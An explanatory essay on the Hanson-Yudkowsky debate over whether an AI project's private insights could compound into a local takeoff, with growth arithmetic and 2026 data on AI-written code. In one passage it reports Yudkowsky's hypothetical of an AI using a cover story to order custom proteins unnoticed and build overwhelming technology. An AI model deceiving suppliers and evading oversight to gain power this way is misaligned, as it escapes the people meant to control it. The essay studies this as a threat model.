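# Whether insight-driven capability gains can stay local to one project

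## The dispute over one project pulling ahead

A group that learns something important about how to build artificial intelligence has an advantage over every group that does not know it. The advantage may be brief, because most inventions spread. Competitors copy them, engineers take them to their next jobs, and other inventors arrive at them independently. But unlike most inventions, AI can do research, including research on AI. A project with better AI might find the next improvement sooner than its rivals, and the one after that sooner still, so that a small lead grows instead of shrinking. If that happened, one company or government could end up with more capability than everyone else put together.

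The argument over whether one project would pull ahead took its present form in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky then shared. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints their posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. ("Foom" is their slang for an AI's sudden growth from modest to overwhelming ability.) Yudkowsky credited the underlying idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had earlier described an "intelligence explosion" in which a smart mind makes itself smarter and then uses the gain to do so again.

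### Insight, cascade, cycle and recursion

Much of the dispute's vocabulary comes from Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008), which lists reasons why progress might come in jumps even when effort is steady.

An **insight**, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His main example is calculus, which Newton used on gravity but which anyone who learns it can apply to other problems. He contrasts this with a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, later evolve a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and go on collecting special cases until those cover nearly everything they meet. They never evolve general addition, which would let them handle every case, because by then it would no longer help them.

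A **cascade** is a series of advances in which each one makes the next, different one easier to reach. Farming led to writing in this way. Settled, repetitive work led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records became writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their lives on one subject. On this account, history sped up after agriculture because each advance happened to make another easier to reach, even though human brains did not improve.

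In a **cycle**, the same step repeats, with its output feeding back in as input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached k = 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggests asking, in much the same way, how many further improvements each improvement sets off in an AI that improves itself. He admits that the comparison is loose, since nobody can apply the same software fix to the same line of code twice, so each improvement has to be a new one. Insights do not cycle either, since repeating Newton's reasoning does not produce a second, more powerful calculus.

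**Recursion**, which Yudkowsky added the following day, means that a process improves whatever is doing the improving. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate illustrates this with a bond. If the bondholder spends the interest every year, the total collected grows linearly, y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. If the bondholder reinvests the interest, the sum grows in proportion to its current size, dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate. Starting from a sum of 1, this gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Similarly, in recursive self-improvement, an AI improves the processes that produce its own intelligence, so gains lead to further gains. Yudkowsky does not think a real AI would follow such a tidy equation.

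Recursion doesn't guarantee much growth either. An optimizing compiler translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Running it on itself makes it faster too, but no better at finding improvements. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster and it uses the time saved to look for more speed. In Yudkowsky's deliberately simple arithmetic, the second pass brings the total gain to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%.

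*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* discusses one group of developers pulling ahead of others in a single sentence near the end. Programmers with insights into intelligence, Yudkowsky wrote, "may acquire discontinuous advantages over others who lack those insights". By "discontinuous" he meant a jump rather than a gain of a few percent a year. An insight in his sense would produce such a jump because it makes a whole class of problems easy to solve at once for whoever has it. It is harder to say how long the others would go on lacking the insight, and the post gives no argument about that.

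Tyrrell, a commenter, objected that Yudkowsky's story about Fermi's reactor established nothing Hanson would dispute. Fermi had a worked-out theory, from which he could predict that the pile would go critical between layers 56 and 57. Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of AI, so his story made a sudden jump plausible but gave no basis for estimating when one would happen or how likely it was.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

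Hanson had opened the exchange on 12 November with a thought experiment about UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools are useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use each round of better tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

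Hanson's closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart, years ahead of nearly everyone, showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had broken up. Since that team did not keep pulling further ahead of the rest of the world, Hanson saw no obvious reason to expect a small team with an AI to do so. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, because a mouse helps with typing but does not change the brain that has to design a better mouse.

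Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson expected worldwide growth through an interdependent economy. In a 1999 essay that he brought into the debate, he argued that innovation in each part of the world depends on advances in all the others, and that visions of a local explosion assume a technology both very powerful and self-sufficient. Yudkowsky, who warned that he might have Hanson's view wrong, took it to be that many specialised AIs would trade knowledge and skills with one another. None of them could produce the acceleration alone,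 and the benefits would flow through a global web of suppliers and customers.

Hanson relied mainly on historical evidence. He counted three times when growth sped up greatly and stayed fast, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and found that the gains were spread more evenly each time, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky replied that essentially unchanged human brains had produced the recent trends, so extrapolating them to a time when AI does the research means extrapolating past a change in their cause. He preferred comparisons with the origins of life and of human minds, where the winner took nearly everything.

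Both Hanson and Yudkowsky had few cases to work with. Hanson called his historical comparison a useful but weak guide, and allowed a 25 to 50% chance that the series of speed-ups would not continue roughly as before. This does not imply the same chance of one AI taking over the world, since the pattern could fail in other ways. Yudkowsky claimed only loose, qualitative conclusions, which makes his view hard to refute or turn into odds.

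Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how much each factor matters, not which factors matter. Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Information leaks and dependence on one another's products narrow the gap, while it widens when past wins lead to further wins. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added a few, including how fast a competitor's output becomes its own input. He focused mostly on that factor and the compounding of past wins. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers.

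Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. The audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterward, when twenty fewer people took a side.

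### Local and distributed takeoff

A takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a **local takeoff**, one project outgrows the rest of the world combined. In a **distributed takeoff**, many projects and firms advance together, each contributing part of the progress.

Hanson has more than once described the scenario in which gains stay local, though he rejects it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes one account in which a single AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" and find a big innovation in the design of AI software. In Hanson's 2011 summary, the improved AI then searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams that share their results, finds one, rebuilds itself around it and searches again, until within weeks it knows more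 than the rest of the world put together. Each step of this scenario requires the insights to stay within the project.

How fast a takeoff is and whether it stays local are separate questions, though much of the writing on takeoff runs them together. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) treats time span and local versus global dynamics as two different ways in which definitions of takeoff vary. In the 2008 debate, Hanson described a growth transition that was fast but shared, in which the world economy might come to double every week to month, where it now takes about two decades. Yudkowsky held that a slower takeoff, lasting two years, could still be local. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

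A takeoff can be slow and still stay local to one project. But a slower takeoff gives rivals more time to learn what the leader knows, which is why speed keeps coming up in arguments about locality.

"Distributed" here refers only to how progress is spread among projects, not to how ordinary people fare. Yudkowsky pointed out that a group of AI projects could trade improvements, stay level with one another and take off together while humans fell behind. An improvement to an AI's code can't be applied to a human brain.

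### Knowledge, lead and gains

When people say that an advance stayed local, they may be talking about the knowledge itself, the lead that it gives, or the power and profit that the project draws from it. These can come apart. Suppose UberTool finds a way to train AI systems at a tenth of the usual cost:

- If it publishes the method but rivals need a year to put it to use, the knowledge has leaked and the lead remains, for that year.
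- If it keeps the method secret and a rival finds a different one that is just as cheap, the knowledge has stayed put and the lead is gone.
- It might keep both and sell its services so cheaply that customers pocket most of the benefit. Then the gains have leaked.
- Or rivals might catch up completely after UberTool has signed its customers to ten-year contracts, in which case the profits stay although the lead does not.

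Engelbart's ideas spread widely, and he captured little of their value. Yudkowsky himself said that Engelbart never took over the world partly because it is hard to stop others from using that kind of knowledge, and therefore hard to keep its value. Gains can also spread within a region but much less beyond it. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, yet by Hanson's reckoning it gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more relative to the rest of the world.

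Hanson thought the first advanced machine minds would probably be emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. He could imagine the leading emulation project being up to about a year ahead and making many trillions more than its competitors, but he did not see how it could get far enough ahead to take over the world.

Of the three, only the lead decides whether a takeoff is local. Secret knowledge is one way to get and keep a lead, but a project could in principle stay ahead with widely known methods if it had enough of something else, such as computing hardware. Even a perfectly kept secret doesn't protect a lead if a rival can catch up without it.

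Other projects can acquire an insight in several ways. The project that has it may sell, license or barter it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this kind of trade at most length, because Yudkowsky doubted that differently built AIs could use one another's improvements. Rivals may also study the project's products and publications and work out how to imitate them. Employees may take unwritten know-how to a competitor, and spies or hackers may steal information the project holds. Finally, a second group may discover the same thing independently, in which case the first project loses its lead without having leaked anything.

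## How a private insight could compound inside one project

If a project keeps an important discovery about AI secret and no rival finds it independently, the project has a lead, but the lead needn't grow. Many companies keep trade secrets for decades without outgrowing the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI project might do better depends on how much of its own progress the project produces.

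### The share of progress a project makes itself

Engelbart's laboratory, like any other, got most of its technology from outside. It didn't make its own chips or generate its own electricity, and its private tools didn't help the people who did. In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (26 November 2008), Yudkowsky calculated that if a project creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work improves the total by 0.5%, which is easy to miss.

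The same calculation works for any share. Set the project's overall rate of progress at 1, and let s be the fraction that it produces itself. If its own work becomes more productive by a fraction b, the new rate is

(1 − s) + s(1 + b) = 1 + sb

The overall gain is therefore the own share times the improvement. For a 50% improvement, an own share of 30% gives a gain of 15%, and an own share of 90% gives 45%.

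The project can then use its faster progress to look for the next improvement. Let r be the size of that next improvement, relative to the overall gain that led to it. If r is 1, for example, a 15% overall gain leads to another 15% improvement in the project's own work, which is worth 0.3 × 15% = 4.5% overall, and so on. Adding up the rounds gives a total gain of

sb / (1 − sr)

as long as sr is below 1. Yudkowsky did not write down this formula, but he described the effect. A low own share reduces k, he wrote, as if only 1% of the uranium in a reactor were available for further fission. In the formula, sr corresponds to k.

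| Own share (s) | First gain from a 50% improvement | Total gain if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 15% | 21% |
| 90% | 45% | 450% |

Raising the share from 30% to 90% triples the first gain but multiplies the total by 21. If r is 1 and the share is 100%, the total has no limit.

A high own share alone doesn't guarantee a large gain. If r is 0.5, the project with a 90% share gains 82% in total and then stops improving. In his post on Engelbart, Yudkowsky used a simpler version of the compiler that runs on itself. It might make itself 50% faster, but only once, because the change doesn't improve its ability to make further changes. In this case, s is 1 because nothing outside the compiler contributes, but r is 0, so the total gain stays at 50%.

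In these terms, Yudkowsky's complaint that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough means that r was low as well as s. Most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share spent struggling with the typewriter, the 20% improvement he expected from a word processor would be only 2%.

### Trade secrets and suppliers

Any company that sells software without the source code is keeping a trade secret. Yudkowsky called this a "cherry on top" of the progress that the company gets from everyone else. The secret gives the company one advantage, but nearly everything else it uses improves at the same rate for its competitors. He imagined a team whose tools make it 50% more productive, which leads to a further 10% gain and then 1%, in a world with a thousand times as many brains outside the team as inside it. Such a team will not progress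 faster than the rest of the world. It can use the tools to make its own people somewhat faster, or sell them and do the same for many others.

Returns can stay well above average for decades without leading to domination. Yudkowsky's example was Warren Buffett, who became very rich as his company, Berkshire Hathaway, grew faster than the overall economy for many years, while the rest of the economy carried on.

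Yudkowsky argued that a local takeoff requires a project to bring in-house as much as possible of the work that drives its progress, which he called swallowing it. His post the next day, *Total Nano Domination*, explains this with molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom. Engelbart had to buy chips from a manufacturer and electricity from a utility. His private tools could not make either one cheaper, and building his own chip factory and power station would have cost a great deal. A sufficiently advanced molecular factory could make its own parts from the surrounding matter, including solar cells and more factories. Because it would supply itself, improvements to the factory would also speed up the production of its supplies.

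Replacing outside research sounds much harder for a project than replacing outside manufacturing, but Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives reasons why it might be easier than it sounds. Yudkowsky argued that people scale badly, partly because nobody can copy an analysis or a skill directly from one head to another. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov won a four-month internet chess game against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. Most people also aren't scientists, and scientists spend years in school and don't work around the clock. Yudkowsky therefore suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the thinking that humanity applies to the relevant problems.

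The chess game is weak evidence for such a large claim. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note that Kasparov was reading the World Team's forum during the game, which gave Kasparov access to his opponents' thinking. A chess team also has to agree on one move at a time, while thousands of research groups can work on different problems. Yudkowsky wrote that the sociology of science was not really his field. If he was badly wrong about how much outside research is worth, an AI project's own share would stay low for longer than he expected.

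*Hard Takeoff* (2 December 2008) predicts that the share will jump and rapid growth will start once an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do, because it will no longer depend on them for new ideas about how to improve itself. To reach that point, it has to be able to rewrite the standard textbook on AI as well as its own code.

### Dependence on the rest of the world

Hanson doubted that anyone could bring so much of the economy in-house and still come out ahead. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argued that futurists habitually imagine technologies and communities far more self-sufficient than real ones. (Autarky means doing without trade.) His examples include space colonies that import almost nothing from Earth and household factories that can make anything. He pointed out that nanotechnology by itself promises only to make manufacturing equipment cheap. That equipment cost about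 5% of GDP when manufacturing as a whole cost about 15%. Making all of manufacturing cheap would also require complete automation, including quality control and error recovery, and therefore much better AI than anyone then had.

Hanson used chips as an example of how progress in one place depends on wealth elsewhere. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. A project that cut itself off from the world economy would lose access to that spending. Hanson noted that when regions were isolated from one another in the past, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

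Hanson knew of no technology that had ever been as powerful and self-sufficient as a local takeoff requires. Its progress would have to depend only on advances within its own area, and a small group would have to be able to keep producing those advances at will. Chris Hibbert, whose message Hanson (2000) answered in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, thought Hanson had underplayed another assumption, that somebody would make the breakthrough far ahead of everyone else.

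Hanson asked whether the benefits of self-sufficiency would outweigh its costs, not whether it was physically possible. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do small groups that trade, and he expected the traders to stay well ahead. A project that makes everything itself at twice the cost has a high own share but may still fall behind rivals that buy from the cheapest supplier. For Yudkowsky's mechanism to pass Hanson's test, the project's improvements have to compound fast enough to offset what it lost by not trading.

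In 2008 Hanson added, in *Whither Manufacturing?*, that there is no general law of increasingly local production. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers. Personal computers made computing more local instead, but by 2008 it was becoming less local again. When a plant processes bulk materials, its throughput grows roughly with its volume and the cost of its machinery with its surface area, so doubling the output raises that cost by only about 60%. This favors big plants, but small local ones save on transport and can offer more variety. Production could become more or less local, and Hanson warned against predicting which from only one or two of these factors.

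He also argued that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that a clever AI could use a good cover story to order custom proteins from commercial laboratories, then use them to build more advanced technology. Hanson found it extreme to suppose that a week-old machine would know enough to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. By this point they were disagreeing about how intelligent the AI would already be, which arguments about nanotechnology could not settle.

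### Why races become less stable

Self-sufficiency can also make a small lead matter more. When a laboratory today demonstrates a battery that is 50% better, rivals have years to respond, because somebody still has to work out how to manufacture it and build a factory. Many such inventions turn out to be too expensive and disappear. Yudkowsky wrote that if every country had molecular factories, the same announcement could leave a defense ministry with five minutes before its rival's weapons used the new battery.

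He then added emulations to the story. Suppose several countries have emulated researchers running at ten thousand times human speed, so that they do about a year of research in fifty minutes of clock time. One country finds a way to make its researchers think 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else. In that time they do an extra half year of work, which they use to find two more 50% improvements. They now run at about 3.4 times their original speed. In another fifty minutes they can do more than three years of research, while a rival that has found nothing does one.

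This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's remark that "as optimizers become more self-swallowing, races between them are more unstable". An optimizer here is anything that searches for better designs, such as a company's research department or an AI. When an improvement has to pass through shared factories and suppliers, rivals have time to get it too. Without those delays, small differences can grow before anyone reacts. But an unstable race doesn't necessarily favor whoever is ahead at the start. Hanson made the related point that big new technologies in general add uncertainty to a contest, which gives hope to those who are behind.

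Yudkowsky qualified the story heavily. If emulations arrived while computers were slow, the first ones might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage. Self-sufficiency can also come in stages. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, then 90%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. If many countries went through these stages at about the same time and shared some of their results, perhaps none would suddenly gain a decisive advantage. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology would develop gradually in this way. He also said he didn't believe in the emulation scenario, and that the world it described could be stable, though it would need stronger stabilizing forces than the present one.

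### Three technology landscapes

Hanson's response, *Total Tech Wars* (29 November 2008), warned against talking this way. Any new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a race or a war. If one side believes the other is committed to total victory, it has reason to stop sharing, suppress dissent and put everything into winning. The other side then has reason to do the same. In Hanson's words, a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimate both the advantage of moving first and the harm of letting others lead.

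He allowed that a big lead was possible. If one group made the last breakthrough needed for emulations when running one cost far less than a human wage, it could gain enormous wealth. It might then refuse to cooperate with anyone and turn its breakthrough into military power. But it could also sell its services for profit and come to depend on other firms, as winners in business normally do.

Yudkowsky answered that whether one project can dominate depends on the technology, regardless of what people expect. He described three possible landscapes.

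| Landscape | If projects don't share their advances | If projects share their advances |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | No project dominates | No project dominates |
| Steep | One project pulls ahead through compounding and dominates | The leader controls only a small fraction of progress and cannot dominate |
| Cliffs | One project can dominate | One project can still dominate |

On the steep landscape, sharing works because it keeps low the share of what each project uses that it produced itself. If most of what a project uses comes from its trading partners, a private 50% improvement hardly compounds.

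Sharing fails on the landscape with cliffs for two reasons. Projects might share everything they know up to some date, and then one of them might make a discovery so big that it could take over. Or a project might leave the agreement, keep following what the others publish, and add private advances of its own. Yudkowsky also put technologies in this category if their advances are naturally hard to share.

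The own-share formula indicates how big a cliff would have to be. A project that produces 1% of its own progress would have to make its work about a hundred times as productive to double its overall speed. A smaller discovery could have the same effect if it also let the project replace what it had been getting from outside, because the project's own share would then rise along with its productivity. Yudkowsky's AI that can do AI theory is a discovery of this kind.

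He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs. He had already listed some reasons in the comments on *Total Nano Domination*. He expected AI to improve itself faster and to run on hardware whose full power nobody yet knew how to use. He also expected insights to create larger gaps between projects, and he doubted that differently built AIs could easily trade improvements.

Hanson's warning that expectations can be self-fulfilling applies only on the steep landscape, as Yudkowsky noted, because only there does the outcome depend on whether projects share. On a smooth landscape, fear of a race wastes money but doesn't produce a winner. If there are cliffs, cooperation may not be enough, even if everyone talks calmly. Hanson accepted that an argument based on the landscape could work in principle, but he hadn't seen one yet. He thought that claiming AI was far more winner-take-all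 than any earlier technology required a very good argument.

Projects have to decide whether to share before they know which landscape they are on. A project that wrongly believes in cliffs may stop sharing, and if the landscape is steep, that could produce the domination it feared. Hanson similarly argued the next day that projects announcing plans for their AIs to take over the world could start a serious conflict, even if AIs cannot easily do so.

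### Models that can explode

Yudkowsky also had a more abstract reason to expect explosive growth. He argued that a process that starts improving itself should either run out of improvements quickly or accelerate beyond human timescales, since steady growth at a pace people can follow would require diminishing returns of just the right strength. The own-share formula behaves somewhat like this, in that gains die away when sr is below 1 and grow from round to round when it is above 1.

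Hanson's *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* (4 December 2008) compared this with the business plans of the dot-com boom, whose sales forecasts stayed flat for a while and then shot up. In the example, a company tries many models of demand for its product, and in nearly all of them demand grows either much more slowly or much faster than the interest rate. The company would lose a million dollars if growth were slow and earn billions if it were fast, so it concludes that it is a great investment even if the chance of fast growth is only 0.1%. Hanson wrote that investors should be skeptical, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Even if half the models predict explosive growth, that is no evidence that half of real companies grow that way.

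He also denied that feedback loops were unique to AI. Larger populations produce more innovators, and better transport lets industries specialize, including the industries that improve transport. Economists' standard models of growth contain many such loops. He thought accelerating growth over human history was the best evidence that acceleration can last. But most of that acceleration happened in the three sudden jumps he had counted, and he expected any future jump to be worldwide too unless sharing information became much harder.

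Yudkowsky replied that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, had grown that way, so no universal law forbids it. He agreed that most AIs wouldn't. But he thought Hanson's loops differed from an AI's because they left the researchers' own brains unchanged. He also argued that many of the diminishing returns in human economies come from bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organizations, and he saw no reason why those would hold back a single mind. Hanson answered that people pick the easiest improvements first, which causes diminishing returns almost everywhere.

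Hanson's objection works against anyone who treats the existence of an explosive model as evidence of explosive growth, but it doesn't show that growth inside an AI project would be slow. A low base rate is a reason to start out skeptical, though measurements of a particular project could outweigh it. For the own-share model, the relevant measurements are how much of its progress the project produces itself and how much each improvement helps it find the next.

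### AI developers in 2026

AI developers now use their own products to build those products, as Hanson's UberTool was supposed to do. Claude, Anthropic's AI, writes more than 80% of the new production code the company merges, according to Ghosh's *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving it.

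These percentages divide up the work done inside a company, while the own share compares that work with what the company gets from outside. If Claude took over all of Anthropic's coding but worked at the same speed as the engineers it replaced, Anthropic's own share would not change. The share rises only if the inside work speeds up or replaces something the company used to get from others.

Coding at Anthropic does seem to have sped up. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times more code per quarter. But more code does not necessarily mean more progress, for much the same reason that Engelbart's word processor did not make people better thinkers. Fiona Fung, who manages two of Anthropic's product teams, said in the same report that "Coding is no longer the bottleneck." Speeding up a step that is no longer the bottleneck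 brings smaller and smaller gains.

Suppose, for illustration, that coding used to take half of a developer's research time and is now eight times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so research as a whole speeds up by 78%. If the developer produces 30% of the progress it uses, the overall gain is about 23%. If coding took only a fifth of the time, research speeds up by 21% and the overall gain is about 6%. Even if coding were instant, the overall gains would be only 30% and 7.5%.

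Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Yudkowsky expected the decisive change to come when an AI could do AI research itself. The figure suggests that this is happening in stages at Anthropic, more like his nanotechnology story, in which machines made a quarter of their own parts and then half. It doesn't rule out a sudden change later, since the last stages could matter most, as in that story, where a machine that made 99% of itself still had to wait for the last chip.

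AI developers depend on other companies for chips and electricity, and their private improvements don't make a chip factory or a power plant run faster. Google designs AI chips of its own but relies on other companies to manufacture them. When rivals share a supplier, a better chip helps all of them. The simple formula, which adds inside and outside progress together, may even overstate the gains from private progress. Training and running AI takes both software and chips, so a developer with much better software may still have to wait for hardware.

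The main way around this is to get more out of the same chips. A method that cuts the computing needed for a given result to a tenth is worth as much, for that purpose, as ten times the hardware, and the project can develop it entirely on its own. Yudkowsky thought an AI might also find a large reserve of computing power to rent. He wrote that even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, that would still be quite a speedup. A developer that already uses nearly every chip it can get has no such reserve and would depend on finding better methods.

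## Whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones

How far one project could get ahead through better methods depends partly on how large each insight is. One group can hold a single large insight, but if the same gain comes from a thousand small ones, many groups will find some of them and no group will hold most.

Suppose two projects start out equally efficient at training AI, and the undiscovered methods would together make training 1,000 times as efficient. Each project is equally likely to make each discovery, and whichever makes it keeps it secret. If a single insight accounts for the whole gain, one project ends up 1,000 times as efficient as the other.

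If the gain instead comes from 100 independent steps of equal size, each step multiplies efficiency by 1,000^(1/100), an improvement of about 7%. Each project finds 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. A project that finds 55 while its rival finds 45 is ten steps ahead, which makes it about twice as efficient. A 60–40 split makes it four times as efficient, but a split at least that uneven happens only about 6% of the time.

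With ten projects instead of two, the luckiest would typically find about 15 steps, worth a factor of 2.8. The others would hold the remaining 85, worth a factor of about 350, so even the leader could gain much more from trading than from secrecy.

These numbers apply when finding one step doesn't help a project find the next. If it does help, as in the compounding that Yudkowsky described, whichever project gets slightly ahead tends to find more of the remaining steps. A hundred small discoveries could then produce nearly as large a gap between projects as one big discovery.

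### Hanson's case for small steps

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large packages instead of many small ones. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), he wrote that unusual lumpiness was the main reason he knew to expect AI progress to be local, since a team that found a big lump might get far ahead. But he thought the research on innovation clearly showed that most of the value comes from many small innovations, and that computer science and AI had followed the same pattern so far.

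Hanson's view of intelligence also suggests that progress comes from many small insights. Responding in 2014 to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he described intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. Human brains do these tasks with a large collection of specialized modules, and he thought a machine that performed well across the same range would probably need thousands of good ones. On this account, there is no single place to improve intelligence. He compared this to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the city square, but industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

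Hanson worked as an AI researcher for nine years, until the mid-1990s. In that time he never saw the choice between reasonable overall architectures make a huge difference to a system. He found that getting many details right mattered much more.

He expected most insights to be narrow as well as small. In a conversation that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded, he pointed out that Google's software advances gave it a big advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He thought intelligence was probably similarly fragmented, so a key insight in one area would not put an AI ahead in all of them. Yudkowsky's model of an insight, by contrast, was calculus, which helps in many fields.

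In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said the biggest jumps in the best locomotive's speed or energy efficiency since about 1800 make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He added that big ideas usually need many small, complementary ones before they work, which evens out the pace of progress. Needing these small ideas also makes a big idea harder to exploit alone, because other groups may have some of them.

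In the same interview, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate now looks much too long, but progress can be fast and still consist of small steps.

Hanson proposed using citation counts to measure lumpiness. If bigger discoveries attract more citations, a lumpier field should have a more unequal distribution. But once researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions look nearly the same in most disciplines. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit the pattern too. In a later note, he acknowledged that citations might depend on a discovery's rank within its field rather than its size. The best paper in a field of tiny advances would then stand out as much as the best paper in a field of huge ones. He thought this unlikely, but citations alone can't rule it out.

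Even if innovations are not lumpy, tasks can be, meaning they are hard to divide among separate systems. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) responds to engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that powerful AI could consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that systems trained as a whole usually outperform systems assembled from parts. Hanson compared such worries to Marx and Engels's prediction, which most scholars no longer believe, that a few giant firms would come to run the economy.

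Since then, single language models have taken over many jobs that separate programs used to do, including translation and answering questions. This counts against Hanson's comparison with industries. A better search engine doesn't improve steelmaking, but a better way to train a language model can improve all the kinds of work it does.

### Yudkowsky's case for large steps

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It played better than the versions that had learned from people. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by his institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky emphasized that the program had discarded everything humans knew about Go and improved, and that it had done so quickly. Most of his 2008 argument had been about AI improving itself, but AlphaGo Zero's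 very rapid gain did not depend on that kind of self-improvement.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero also counted against Hanson on locality. As he understood Hanson's view, one laboratory shouldn't be able to get far ahead, because applying AI to any subject takes many components that other companies develop and sell. But AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build it, Google had chips that others couldn't get, DeepMind had unusual expertise in using existing ideas, or both.

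Neither explanation involves a secret insight. Yudkowsky says the main ideas were already available, so AlphaGo Zero better supports the claim that a simple system can improve quickly than the claim that a private discovery can keep a project ahead.

Hanson replied that seeing one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size, and that the same holds for one big advance in AI and estimates of how AI advances vary. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also thought a system with one narrow skill couldn't provide much evidence about how complex a broadly capable one has to be. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo looked like a lump of progress, but no bigger than others in the past 70 years of computing.

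The earthquake comparison is a good reason not to generalize from AlphaGo Zero, but large insights could still be important. Nearly all earthquakes are small, yet the few largest release most of the energy. Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree that nearly all insights are small and still disagree about whether the largest one matters more than all the others combined.

Yudkowsky made a further argument in 2021, in an exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI's effects to build up gradually. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has a large effect on the world. Yudkowsky answered that an AI built with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of one built with all 20. He argued that AlphaGo added very little to all the existing technology it relied on, but still broke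 the trend in how well computers played Go. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

A reader of Hanson's 2018 post made a similar point about the first nuclear bomb. None of the many improvements that went into it produced an explosion alone, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

Small insights can produce a big jump if they work only in combination. The example with 100 steps left this possibility out, because it assumed that each step adds 7% regardless of which others a project has. If a system instead needs all 100 steps to work, the first 99 add nothing and the last one supplies the whole thousandfold gain.

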